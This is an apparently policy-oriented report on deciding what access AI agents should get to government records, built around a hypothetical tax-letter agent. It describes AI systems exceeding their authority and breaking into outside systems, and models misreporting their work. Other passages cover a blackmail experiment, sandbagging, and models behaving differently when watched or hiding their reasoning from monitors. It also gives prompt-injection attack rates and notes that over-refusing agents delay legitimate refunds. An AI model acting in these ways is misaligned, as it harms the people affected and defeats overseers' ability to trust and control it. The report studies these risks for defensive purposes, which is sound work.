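The largest case of harm from automated decisions about benefits also comes from Australia, though it involved no AI agent. From 2015 the government used a scheme known as Robodebt to look for overpaid benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those for which they had correctly reported no income. The government treated the difference as a debt unless the person could disprove it.

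Australia's Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people under the Robodebt scheme. A royal commission in 2023 described the scheme as crude, cruel and unlawful.

The software did what its designers intended, and the income figures were mostly accurate. The failures were in the legal review and the human check. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the method had no basis in law, and the scheme had largely removed human checking to save staff time. A trial on a few hundred old cases, with payslips to compare against, would have exposed the averaging problem. An agent that could read payslips might have made fewer errors, but it would still have been enforcing debts with no legal basis.

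### What the record leaves out

Outsiders discovered much of what is known about OpenAI's agents, partly by luck. Transluce could study the Education Department traffic because the agents had sent it through a Portuguese web archive that kept copies. If the agents had sent the requests directly, only the department and OpenAI would have had logs of them.

Companies also have a lot of freedom over what to disclose. *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German website for software developers. The agents may also have tried to impersonate the site's administrators, according to a letter of 9 September from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026). On 5 September, the day after outside researchers published their findings, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.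 In a statement quoted by CTech, it said its disclosure practices "need to expand for this new phase of model capabilities". OpenAI has since published six reports of concerning behaviour and a framework for future disclosures, according to NPR.

OpenAI appears so often here partly because people have been looking at it. Several other companies have reported that their models behaved unpredictably or broke into outside systems. A developer with no reported incidents may have kept worse logs, so the number of public incidents is a poor basis for choosing a vendor.

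The Daily Herald reported that agencies refused to give GAO information for its reviews of DOGE, although the health department said it had been responsive. With that information, the reviews might have shown which records DOGE's staff put into AI tools.

Few incidents involving authorized agents have been recorded, which is hard to interpret. Few agencies have connected an agent to a sensitive database, so there have been few chances for one to go wrong. The checks may also be working. But the most common failure of an agent like Version A would be a summary that leaves out a document, and nobody files an incident report about that, because the taxpayer who waits a few more months for a refund assumes the agency is slow.

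### The incidents against the checks

Most of the failures below involved technical permissions or the lack of a realistic test before use. The incidents provide almost no evidence about how well the authorization to operate or FedRAMP certification works, because public accounts don't establish that either covered the use that went wrong. The agencies had no approval decision to make about the uninvited agents, and the first safeguard was the developer's control over its own agents.

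| Incident | Who allowed the access | Known scale | Check that was missing or failed | Check that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit agent, 2025 | The user | About 2,400 database entries | Limits on write access; separate test database | Rollback |
| Microsoft Copilot, 2026 | Organisations that used it | Not disclosed | Vendor's filter for labelled emails | Mailbox permissions, according to Microsoft |
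| New South Wales flood records, 2025 | Nobody | Up to 3,000 people | Barrier to uploads | None known |
| CISA's acting director, 2025 | The department, through an exception | Number of documents not disclosed | Review of the particular use | Automated alerts, after the upload |
| Veterans Affairs contracts, 2025 | DOGE and the department | More than 2,000 contracts flagged | Testing before use | Staff review, to an unknown extent |
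| SEC and Census sites, 2026 | Nobody beyond ordinary public access | Not disclosed | Developer's control of its agents | Protection of non-public data, according to the agencies |
| Education Department site, 2026 | Nobody beyond ordinary public access | More than 200,000 requests | Developer's control of its agents | The site's handling of bad input |
| Medicare statistics portal, 2026 | Nobody beyond ordinary public access | Some internal files; no personal records found | Developer's control of its agents; the server's access controls | Unclear |
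| Robodebt, from 2015 (no agent) | The government | About 433,000 people | Legal review; testing; human checking | The courts, years later |

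## What tests of a model's behaviour measure

Alignment evaluations test whether a model acts as intended, while capability tests measure whether it can do a task. A model could summarise every taxpayer's letter accurately and still open files it had no reason to open, so an agency needs both kinds of evidence.

In most alignment evaluations, testers build a simulated workplace, give the model tools and a job, and score what it does over many runs. Five kinds of evaluation are relevant to an agent that reads government records. The table shows how each applies to the hypothetical tax agent.

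| What the test measures | What the testers set up | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to prompt injection | A letter contains an instruction aimed at software | The agent carries out the instruction |
| Staying within its authority | The record that would settle the case is off limits | The agent tries to get around the restriction |
| Protecting confidential data | Somebody with no right to a record asks for it | The agent reveals it |
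| Honest reporting | A look-up fails halfway through the case | The summary implies that the look-up worked |
| Harmful action when goals conflict | The agent has a target that it can't meet honestly | The agent falsifies or hides something to meet it |

Developers run most of these tests themselves and publish the results in system cards. Most evaluations in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for instance, took place inside the company.

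### Prompt injection

Prompt injection has the best public data. A useful starting point is a January 2025 study by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests that used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks from researchers at ETH Zurich. The agent works in an office, a travel service, a Slack workspace or a bank. The user gives it a legitimate task, and while working on it the agent comes across a planted instruction to do something else. The agent fails if it completes the planted task.

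The model was an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best performers on AgentDojo at the time. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some office tasks and tested them on others they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings. The model hadn't changed, so the 11 percent mostly reflected how familiar the old attacks were.

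CAISI also looked at persistence. It took five planted tasks and tried each attack 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 57 percent, at least one of 25 attempts would succeed almost every time. The actual success rate over 25 attempts was lower because the model carried out some planted tasks far more readily than others. An agency therefore can't tell from an average whether its own set-up is one of the weak ones.

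#### Where newer models stand

Results have improved a lot since then but vary with the setting. The figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat (for Opus 4.6) and TechFeed (for the two later models).

| Model | Test | Success on one attempt | Success after repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
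| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no safeguards | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |

Only the last two rows are directly comparable. Both use a benchmark that Anthropic developed with Gray Swan, AISI and CAISI because Claude models had come close to a perfect score on the previous one. It has 1,130 attacks and 28 scenarios, which cover coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. In the two Opus 4.6 rows, the model was immune in one setting and easy to hijack in the other, so relying on a single number for a model can be misleading.

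Opus 5 also withstood every attack in 129 web browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This doesn't establish that the failure rate is zero. When nothing fails in *n* independent trials, a true failure rate of up to about 3/*n* is still plausible, which here is 2.3 percent of similar scenarios. An agency's scenarios may differ from those tested, in which case this estimate wouldn't apply.

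If one in every thousand of the 200,000 letters that Version A reads in a year contained a hidden instruction, it would face 200 attacks a year. At Opus 5's single-attempt rate, about two attacks would succeed every five years, compared with 162 a year at the 81 percent rate that CAISI measured in the older model.

The lower estimate assumes that real attacks are no more effective than the benchmark's. A fraudster can practise on a commercial model for weeks and send the tax agency only the letter that worked, so a limit on letters per taxpayer wouldn't help much. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 competitors made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against every model. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too, but the reverse was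 seldom true.

Buyers also have a reason to compare models, because the number of successful attacks in the contest differed sharply from one to another, and more capable models weren't consistently safer.

Resisting a stranger's instructions is also different from refusing a dishonest user. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test. But in tests of coding and computer use, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. An agency worried about corrupt staff as well as letters containing hostile instructions would need both results.

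### Staying within granted authority

This test matters because research agents have attacked the websites they were using. A developer can put a restriction in a simulation and see whether the model respects it, or monitor the model in real use.

Anthropic monitored Opus 5 inside the company and caught occasional attempts to get around network restrictions or safety filters and, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. Together, these attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of the monitored completions. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate aim.

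A completion is one response from a model. Version A would need about six per case, one for each of five look-ups and one for the summary, or 1.2 million a year. At a rate of 0.01 percent, it would make up to 120 attempts a year to get past a restriction. The true number could be much lower, because the agent's tools would give it few ways to try, or higher, because Version A would meet restrictions more often than most agents do.

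The most informative case is a task with no legitimate solution, because a test made up entirely of solvable cases can't show whether the agent would stop and report the problem. AISI created one by accident when it misconfigured a cybersecurity test. The model kept trying to cheat, and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. An alert went off, and the attempt did no damage. Tax casework also has such tasks, such as confirming an address that appears only in a former husband's file. The correct response is to stop and tell the caseworker.

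### Protecting confidential data

The most elaborate planted task in CAISI's 2025 study required the agent to email the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and send the user a ransom demand. This attack succeeded less often than most of the others. CAISI pointed out that an average success rate gives this attack the same weight as one that only sends a harmless email, although it would do far more damage, and recommended looking at the rate for each task separately.

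One scenario in a public contest in spring 2025 was closer to the handling of government records. In it, a user persuades an AI medical assistant to open and disclose another patient's file, which is much like a caseworker asking the tax agent about a neighbour.

Neither test closely resembles a tax agency's work. The CAISI agent handled one person's files, while a tax database holds records on millions of people, some of whom share a return. Someone forging a letter is also unlikely to ask for anything as blatant as a ransom. They might just suggest that the enclosures are complete, and the agent would fail by repeating this in its summary. CAISI's method could detect that failure if testers made it the planted task. But it couldn't detect an unprompted disclosure, such as a summary that mentions a taxpayer's illness for no reason.

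### Honest reporting

Testers can score honesty with fairly little ambiguity in a simulation, because they can compare the agent's account of what it did with a log of its actions. Replit's coding agent, which reported that nobody could undo a deletion it had made, would have failed such a test.

Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but also made slightly more false factual claims, which can happen if it declines to answer less often. In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, Opus 4.8 might answer 60 correctly and 20 incorrectly and decline 20, while Opus 5 might answer 70 correctly and 24 incorrectly and decline 6.

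Whether this is an improvement depends on what the agent is used for. The caseworker looks at the lease when the tax agent reports that it can't tell whether the lease covers the right dates, but probably won't if the agent confidently gives the wrong dates.

Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 also covered lazy investigation and uncritical reporting of flawed results. These are probably the most relevant tests in the system card for Version A, because its most likely failure is leaving a document out of a summary.

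### Harmful action when goals conflict

In these tests, the model has a goal, and the testers create a situation in which honest behaviour would get in the way of it. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic had models handle email at an invented company. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. The models tested are now several generations old, and the scenario made blackmail unusually easy.

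Another kind of test gives the model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, while a monitor looks for signs of the harmful task. SHADE-Arena, which Anthropic ran on Opus 5, works this way. It measures whether the model could hide sabotage if it tried, but not whether it would choose to try.

Anthropic's results on Opus 5's behaviour are encouraging. The model had the best scores to date on the company's automated behavioural audit. Internal monitoring found no malicious actions, evasion of oversight or sandbagging (deliberately performing badly on a test). That finding depends on how well the monitoring detects such conduct, because a model skilled at concealment would produce the same result.

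### Does the model know it is being tested?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. In the blackmail experiment, Claude made the threat more often when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. AISI has also found that models sometimes perform differently when they are monitored, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

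If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its published scores are too favourable. Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems belonging to other organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. A model may attack a target it would otherwise leave alone if it believes the target is part of an exercise, so these cases could overstate the danger in ordinary use. They also show that a developer can be wrong about the conditions of its own test. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. A later search of 481 million found no other cases as serious.

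An agency could make its tests harder to recognise by using real letters from closed cases instead of invented ones. But that would expose real taxpayers' data to a system the agency hadn't yet approved.

### Reasoning that the model does not write down

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read this text for signs of trouble. It helps a tester tell whether an agent skipped a document by mistake or on purpose. It also contributes much to a model's monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

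This evidence is getting weaker. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), based on the institute's tests of models before release, concludes that several properties that make monitoring possible are declining. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are declining faster than the researchers expected.

One test measures how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any steps. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra managed problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous best. Newer models are also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when testers tell them to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use, when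 nobody has asked them to.

The minutes for maths problems don't translate directly to casework, but comparing a lease with an address history isn't hard for these models. If a model can do it without writing out its steps, a tester may have only the queries and the summary to read.

Models will probably keep getting harder to monitor through their written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models get better at unwritten reasoning as they get better at predicting text, which is what developers first train them to do. Some design changes have the same effect. Further training by trial and error can also give a model more control over what it writes. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect, but expects monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent.

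### The tested model and the deployed one

A test score applies to a particular model with particular tools and safeguards, and an agency may use a different combination. VentureBeat reports that in one coding test of Opus 4.8, attackers succeeded on 7.03 percent of single attempts without the developer's extra safeguards and 2.09 percent with them. For Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface, safeguards reduced the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6 to 57.1 percent. An official relying on the lower figure needs to confirm that the service the agency is buying includes the same safeguards.

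System cards differ in whether the tests they report were run with safeguards in place. Unless stated otherwise, Anthropic tested the final version of Opus 5 with its safeguards. It tested Opus 5.5 as a coding and computer-use agent without the additional safeguards it applies in its products. This is a harsher test of the model itself, but the results are a less reliable guide to how the product behaves.

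Model size also affects the results. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5, from one of its cheaper lines, improved on its predecessor on most alignment measures but fell short of recent Opus and Mythos models. An agency that read the Opus results but chose Sonnet to save money would be relying on evidence about a different model. System cards also don't cover the agency's own standing instructions, database tools or mail.

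### Anthropic's risk assessment and METR's review

Anthropic uses its tests and other evidence to reach an overall judgement about catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend. It is most concerned about systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can act on their own and hide what they are doing.

The August 2026 risk report argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that the misalignment the company knows about is unlikely to do much harm. It also argues that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how the company trained these models, and the alignment tests. If the company did miss some misalignment,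 the report argues, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that the company raised its rating of the risk from very low to low because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave low risk as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples omitted from the public version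 made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR and Anthropic therefore agree on the rating but disagree about how much the evidence supports it. This disagreement matters because limited capability will stop being reassuring as models improve, while good safeguards could remain effective.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. Both the report and the review are about catastrophic risk, so a low rating would be consistent with a tax agent delaying 2,000 refunds a year through careless summaries.

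### What outside evaluators can see

Until recently, outside evaluators usually had brief access to a finished model. For its test of Claude Opus 5.5 before release, METR (2026) had ten business days of access through Anthropic's programming interface. METR studied whether the model could speed up AI research and did not try to assess its alignment. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a wider pilot assessment of the agents they use internally, which METR published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

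Anthropic went further on 15 October, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access like that of employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have company equipment, desks and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture.

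METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and describe in general terms what was missing, but a government official reading the assessment still has to take much of it on trust.

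Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic thinks evaluators need to understand how tests of advanced models can go wrong and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. It is in early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face.

More access alone won't produce results that others can check. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter. An agency can't send its own staff to work inside Anthropic or OpenAI, but it could rerun a published test on the model, tools and instructions it plans to use.

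## From test results to access decisions

An alignment evaluation describes how a model behaves across many situations, while an access decision is about one agent, one database and one set of permissions. A tax agency could use the same model to answer general questions about tax forms and to run Version A, the invented agent that summarises taxpayers' letters. The model's published test scores would be the same for both uses, but only Version A could disclose somebody's income.

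Even a single agent needs several access decisions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that permission to read a document does not have to include permission to send it anywhere. Version A needs separate permissions to read a record, to send it to the vendor that hosts the model, and to show the summary to an employee.

Anthropic divides an agent into four layers: the model, its tools, the software that runs it step by step, and the environment that limits what it can reach. Most security testing focuses on the model, although the last two layers have more effect on how much damage is done when something goes wrong. Anthropic also says that regulated organisations have no standard way to test for security threats in their own use cases, so they can't make an informed decision about accepting the risk.

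### Which tests bear on which permissions

Some tests are still useful to an official who sets permissions. The table is a rough guide for the tax agency.

| Kind of test | Permission it could inform | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the agency's own cases | Which tables the agent needs, and whether it should do the task at all | Strong |
| Honest reporting | Whether employees may rely on the agent's account of what it checked | Moderate |
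| Resistance to prompt injection | Whether an agent that reads outsiders' letters may also change records or send text out | Moderate |
| Staying within its authority | Whether the agent may write its own queries or must use fixed ones | Moderate, if some test tasks have no legitimate solution |
| Protecting confidential data | Which employees may use the agent, and whether it may draft letters to the public | Moderate |
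| Ability to hide sabotage | How far the agency can rely on monitoring instead of tighter limits | Weak |
| Harmful action when goals conflict | No particular permission, though a bad result is a reason to reject the model | Weak |
| Rating of catastrophic risk | None | No useful link |
| Hate speech or political bias | None | No useful link |

A bad test result is often more useful than a good one for deciding what access to give a model. If a model frequently obeys hidden instructions, the agency should clearly not let it send email. The case for letting it send email is still weak if it rarely obeys them, because an attacker can use methods that the testers didn't try.

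AuthorizationBench, a set of tests described in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), comes closest to what an official needs. Each test is based on a real case in which an agent exceeded its authority. The testers write down the task and the forbidden actions, then score separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it took any of those actions. The tax agency could write similar tests for Version A. The task might be to check a change of address, and the forbidden actions might include opening a former husband's file and describing a document the agent never opened.

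*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says that such tests are still underdeveloped and that studies almost always omit the false denial rate, which measures how often the system blocks legitimate actions. Without that figure, an agent that refused every difficult case would get a perfect score for staying within its authority, even though its refusals would delay honest filers' refunds.

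### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the agency runs Version A on 3,000 closed cases and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean result in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an agent has no failures in 3,000 trials, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1 percent. The agency can convert this rate into a number of people by multiplying it by the caseload. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does the same calculation for chatbot queries. Version A handles 200,000 cases a year, so this test result is compatible with anywhere from zero to about 200 failures a year.

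The agency can also start from the number of failures it would accept. If *Q* is the number of cases a year and *F* is the highest acceptable number of expected failures, then:

clean trials needed ≈ 3*Q*/*F*

Limiting expected failures to one a year would take 600,000 clean trials, which is three years of the agent's normal work. Somebody also has to score the trials. At ten minutes each, the cost rises quickly:

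| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Expected failures a year at that rate | Hours of scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 | 500 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 | 5,000 |
| 600,000 | 0.0005% | 1 | 100,000 |

Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that small tests work well for common failures and badly for rare ones, and that testers can calculate in advance which kind they are dealing with. If Version A leaves an important document out of 1 percent of its summaries, a test of 3,000 cases should find about 30 bad ones. From those 30 failures, the agency could estimate that between about 1,350 and 2,850 taxpayers would be affected each year. That is precise enough to compare two models or decide how many employees should check the summaries.

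The agency has to define what counts as a failure before it starts testing. It will record far more failures if it includes every missing document than if it includes only those that would have changed the decision.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. If the agency made its 3,000 cases by writing ten versions of each of 300 letters, an agent that misread one version would probably misread others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 trials count as about 1,580 independent ones, and the number of failures consistent with a clean test rises from 200 to about 380. Kaur describes this correction as an approximation.

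The trials must also resemble the real work. If every test letter is typed but 5 percent of real letters are handwritten, an agent that can't read handwriting would pass the test perfectly and then fail on 10,000 letters a year. Testing it on more typed letters would not reveal the problem. Kaur compared two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The comparison used ordinary queries, so it doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

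### Attackers and hidden aims

A failure rate of 0.1 percent is a greater risk when somebody is trying to cause the failure. If each attack has an independent 0.1 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attacks works is about 63 percent. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so the true figure could be much higher.

The same problem arises when testers count their own attacks. In Kaur's view, an expert who tries a hundred attacks, basing each one on the last, has run one trial. If six experts each spent a week attacking Version A and all failed, the agency would have six trials without a successful attack, even if the experts had sent 3,000 letters between them. The 95 percent upper bound on an expert's chance of success would then be 39 percent.

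A skilled attack can still provide a lot of evidence if the agency knows how good the attackers are. To find out, the agency could have the same experts attack a deliberately weakened version of the agent. Suppose they break a weak agent nine times out of ten and a sound one once in ten. If they then tried once to break Version A and failed, the odds that it is weak would fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that an ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide that much evidence about a failure rate of one in a thousand. The experts' success rate against sound agents is difficult to measure, because the agency would need an agent that everyone agrees is sound.

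Misaligned intent is even harder to test for, because a model with a hidden aim may not fail at a steady rate. Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that no finite test can rule out an attacker who does nothing until the system is approved. Singh's attacker is an outsider who can alter what the agent reads, but the reasoning also applies to a model that behaves well until it gets access. The 3,000 clean cases are therefore no evidence against such a model, though this doesn't make one likely.

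An agent that keeps retrying a task can be more dangerous if it remembers its progress. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines tasks that an agent can complete only by passing several steps in order. In one example, the agent had failed all ten trials of each of four steps. The researchers wanted 97.5 percent confidence that its chance of finishing the whole task was at most 1 percent. The test results supported this for up to 169 attempts if every failure sent the agent back to the start, but for only up to 10 if it kept its progress. This is another reason for Version A to remember nothing between cases.

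Test results can put an upper limit on the risk from random errors, provided the test cases resemble the real ones. They can do the same for deliberate attacks only if the attackers are no better than the testers, and they can't do it for misaligned intent.

### Three ways to use the results

#### A minimum standard for any access

The General Services Administration (GSA) requires AI models to pass tests before it adds them to USAi, its platform where federal employees can try them out. FedScoop reports that each model goes through three evaluations: one for safety problems such as hate speech, one for how well it answers questions, and a round of red-teaming, in which testers try to make it misbehave. "We approve model families based on their passing of these evaluation sets," GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, told FedScoop. In March 2026, GSA announced that it would work with CAISI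 on more consistent tests.

The main argument for a minimum standard is that permissions can't fix some faults. A model that often invents facts will do so whichever database it reads. GSA can also test a model once on behalf of all agencies, including small ones with nobody qualified to test it. A few hundred trials may be enough, because the faults that matter most at this stage are common.

Passing a test is much less informative than failing one. GSA's safety team investigated problems with xAI's Grok 4, and an office at the agency decided that staff could use the model within the team's guidelines, FedScoop reported. But The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported that Grok was still not available on USAi, largely because of safety concerns. Both decisions were about whether to offer the model, so they don't help an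 official decide whether it may read tax returns. Approving a whole family of models is also risky, because a cheaper model may behave worse than the best one.

#### More access for more evidence

Several researchers want more independent agents to undergo more testing. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would set the maximum autonomy for an agent based on its model, instructions, tools and environment. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) would require more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each higher level, but leaves the numbers to whoever runs the scheme.

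*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines five levels, which would apply to the tax agency roughly as follows.

| Level | What the agent may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Observe only | Log which letters have arrived |
| A1 | Analyse and recommend | Version A, which drafts summaries |
| A2 | Act after a person approves | Place a hold once an employee confirms it |
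| A3 | Act alone within set limits | Version B, which places holds itself |
| A4 | Act and delegate to other agents | Direct other agents that place holds |

Access levels let the agency grant something between full access and none. An agent can start with work where mistakes do little harm, and developers have a reason to produce better evidence. The agency can also reduce the testing it needs by tightening a limit. Suppose it would accept 20 wrong holds a year from Version B. If the agent could place 200,000 holds a year, the agency would need 30,000 clean trials. If the agent ran only eight hours a day, 250 days a year, a cap of ten holds an hour would limit it to 20,000 holds a year, and the agency would need only 3,000 clean trials.

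Autonomy is a poor measure of how much harm an agent can do by reading. An agent that summarises security-clearance files would be at A1, the same level as one that summarises public comments on a new regulation. The five-level scheme treats autonomy and permission as separate questions, so an agency that adopted it would still need a second scale for the sensitivity of the records. Higher pass marks also don't solve the problem of a model behaving differently once it has access than it did in testing.

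#### Access designed for an untrustworthy model

The third approach is to assume that the model will sometimes do the worst thing its permissions allow, and to grant only permissions for which that would be tolerable. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, so designers should plan as if an attacker could use the agent's tools directly, and rely on safeguards outside the model. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model.

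The post also recommends a rule from a discussion between two software developers: when a model reads someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. This is awkward for Version A because, in a suspected identity theft, the agency doesn't yet know whether the letter came from the taxpayer or the thief. A thief has no right to see any of the file, so under a strict reading the model that reads the letter shouldn't read the tax records either. The agency could use separate models for the letter and the records, which would make the summary somewhat worse, or accept the risk because only an employee will see the result.

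AI developers give similar advice. Anthropic wants organisations to ask how much damage a compromised model could do, as well as whether someone could compromise it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that controls must still work when an agent is mistaken or misaligned. OpenAI suggests identifying the most consequential action an agent can complete before someone else has to make a decision, which is reading a record for Version A and placing a hold on a refund for Version B. Both companies have an interest in making customers responsible for security, but they also admit that their own products can fail, which makes the advice more credible.

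*Before the Tool Call* (2026) calls the gap between what agents can do and what they should do "an authorization problem, not an alignment problem". Its evidence includes an exercise in which researchers attacked six agents over 14 days. The agents disclosed Social Security numbers after an attacker changed a single verb in the request. A rule in the database could have stopped that disclosure however the request was worded.

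This is the best basis for deciding what an agent can reach, because it is the only approach of the three that still works against a skilled attacker or a model with hidden aims. But it overstates what permissions can do. Version A can leave a lease out of a summary without extra permission, and no database rule can make it include the lease. For such errors, the agency needs the measured failure rate. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its five partner agencies combine the last two approaches. They want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, widen access in stages, and use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or withdraw it.

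### The comparison with security clearances

Governments already separate trustworthiness from access when they vet people. A US security clearance means investigators have looked into someone's background and officials have judged that person eligible for classified information up to a certain level. To see a particular file, the holder also needs a "need to know", which means their work requires the information. An analyst with a top-secret clearance who studies Russian submarines has no right to read about an informant in Brazil.

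An alignment evaluation is something like a background investigation, and the agent's permissions are something like need to know. The comparison helps explain why an excellent test result doesn't justify broad access. Even an agent that had never failed a test would have no reason to open the file of a taxpayer whose case it wasn't handling.

The comparison works least well for the background investigation. Investigators can examine years of a person's real conduct, much of it from before the person applied, whereas evaluators mostly watch a model in simulations, which it may recognise as such. A cleared employee also changes little from month to month, but a vendor can replace a model overnight.

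The number of copies of a model also matters. If one in a thousand cleared employees is untrustworthy, an office of 100 caseworkers has about a 90 percent chance of employing none, and a single untrustworthy caseworker would handle about 1 percent of the cases. If the office instead gives the work to copies of one model with a hidden aim, those copies handle all the cases.

Need to know also depends partly on people recognising the limits of their own jobs. OpenAI gives the example of a system that processes invoices and finds that a subscription for document-signing software is about to lapse. An employee would see that renewing it means entering a new contract, and would ask a manager. Conventional software would stop because no rule covers the situation. An agent might decide that the renewal helps with its task and pay, even though nobody had authorized the contract. Its permissions could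 cover both the supplier and the amount.

Software can check an agent's need to know at every query, which makes an agent easier to control than a person in one respect. Agencies often give employees standing access to more files than they need and trust them not to open the extra ones, because checking every request would slow them down.

### A safety case for Version A

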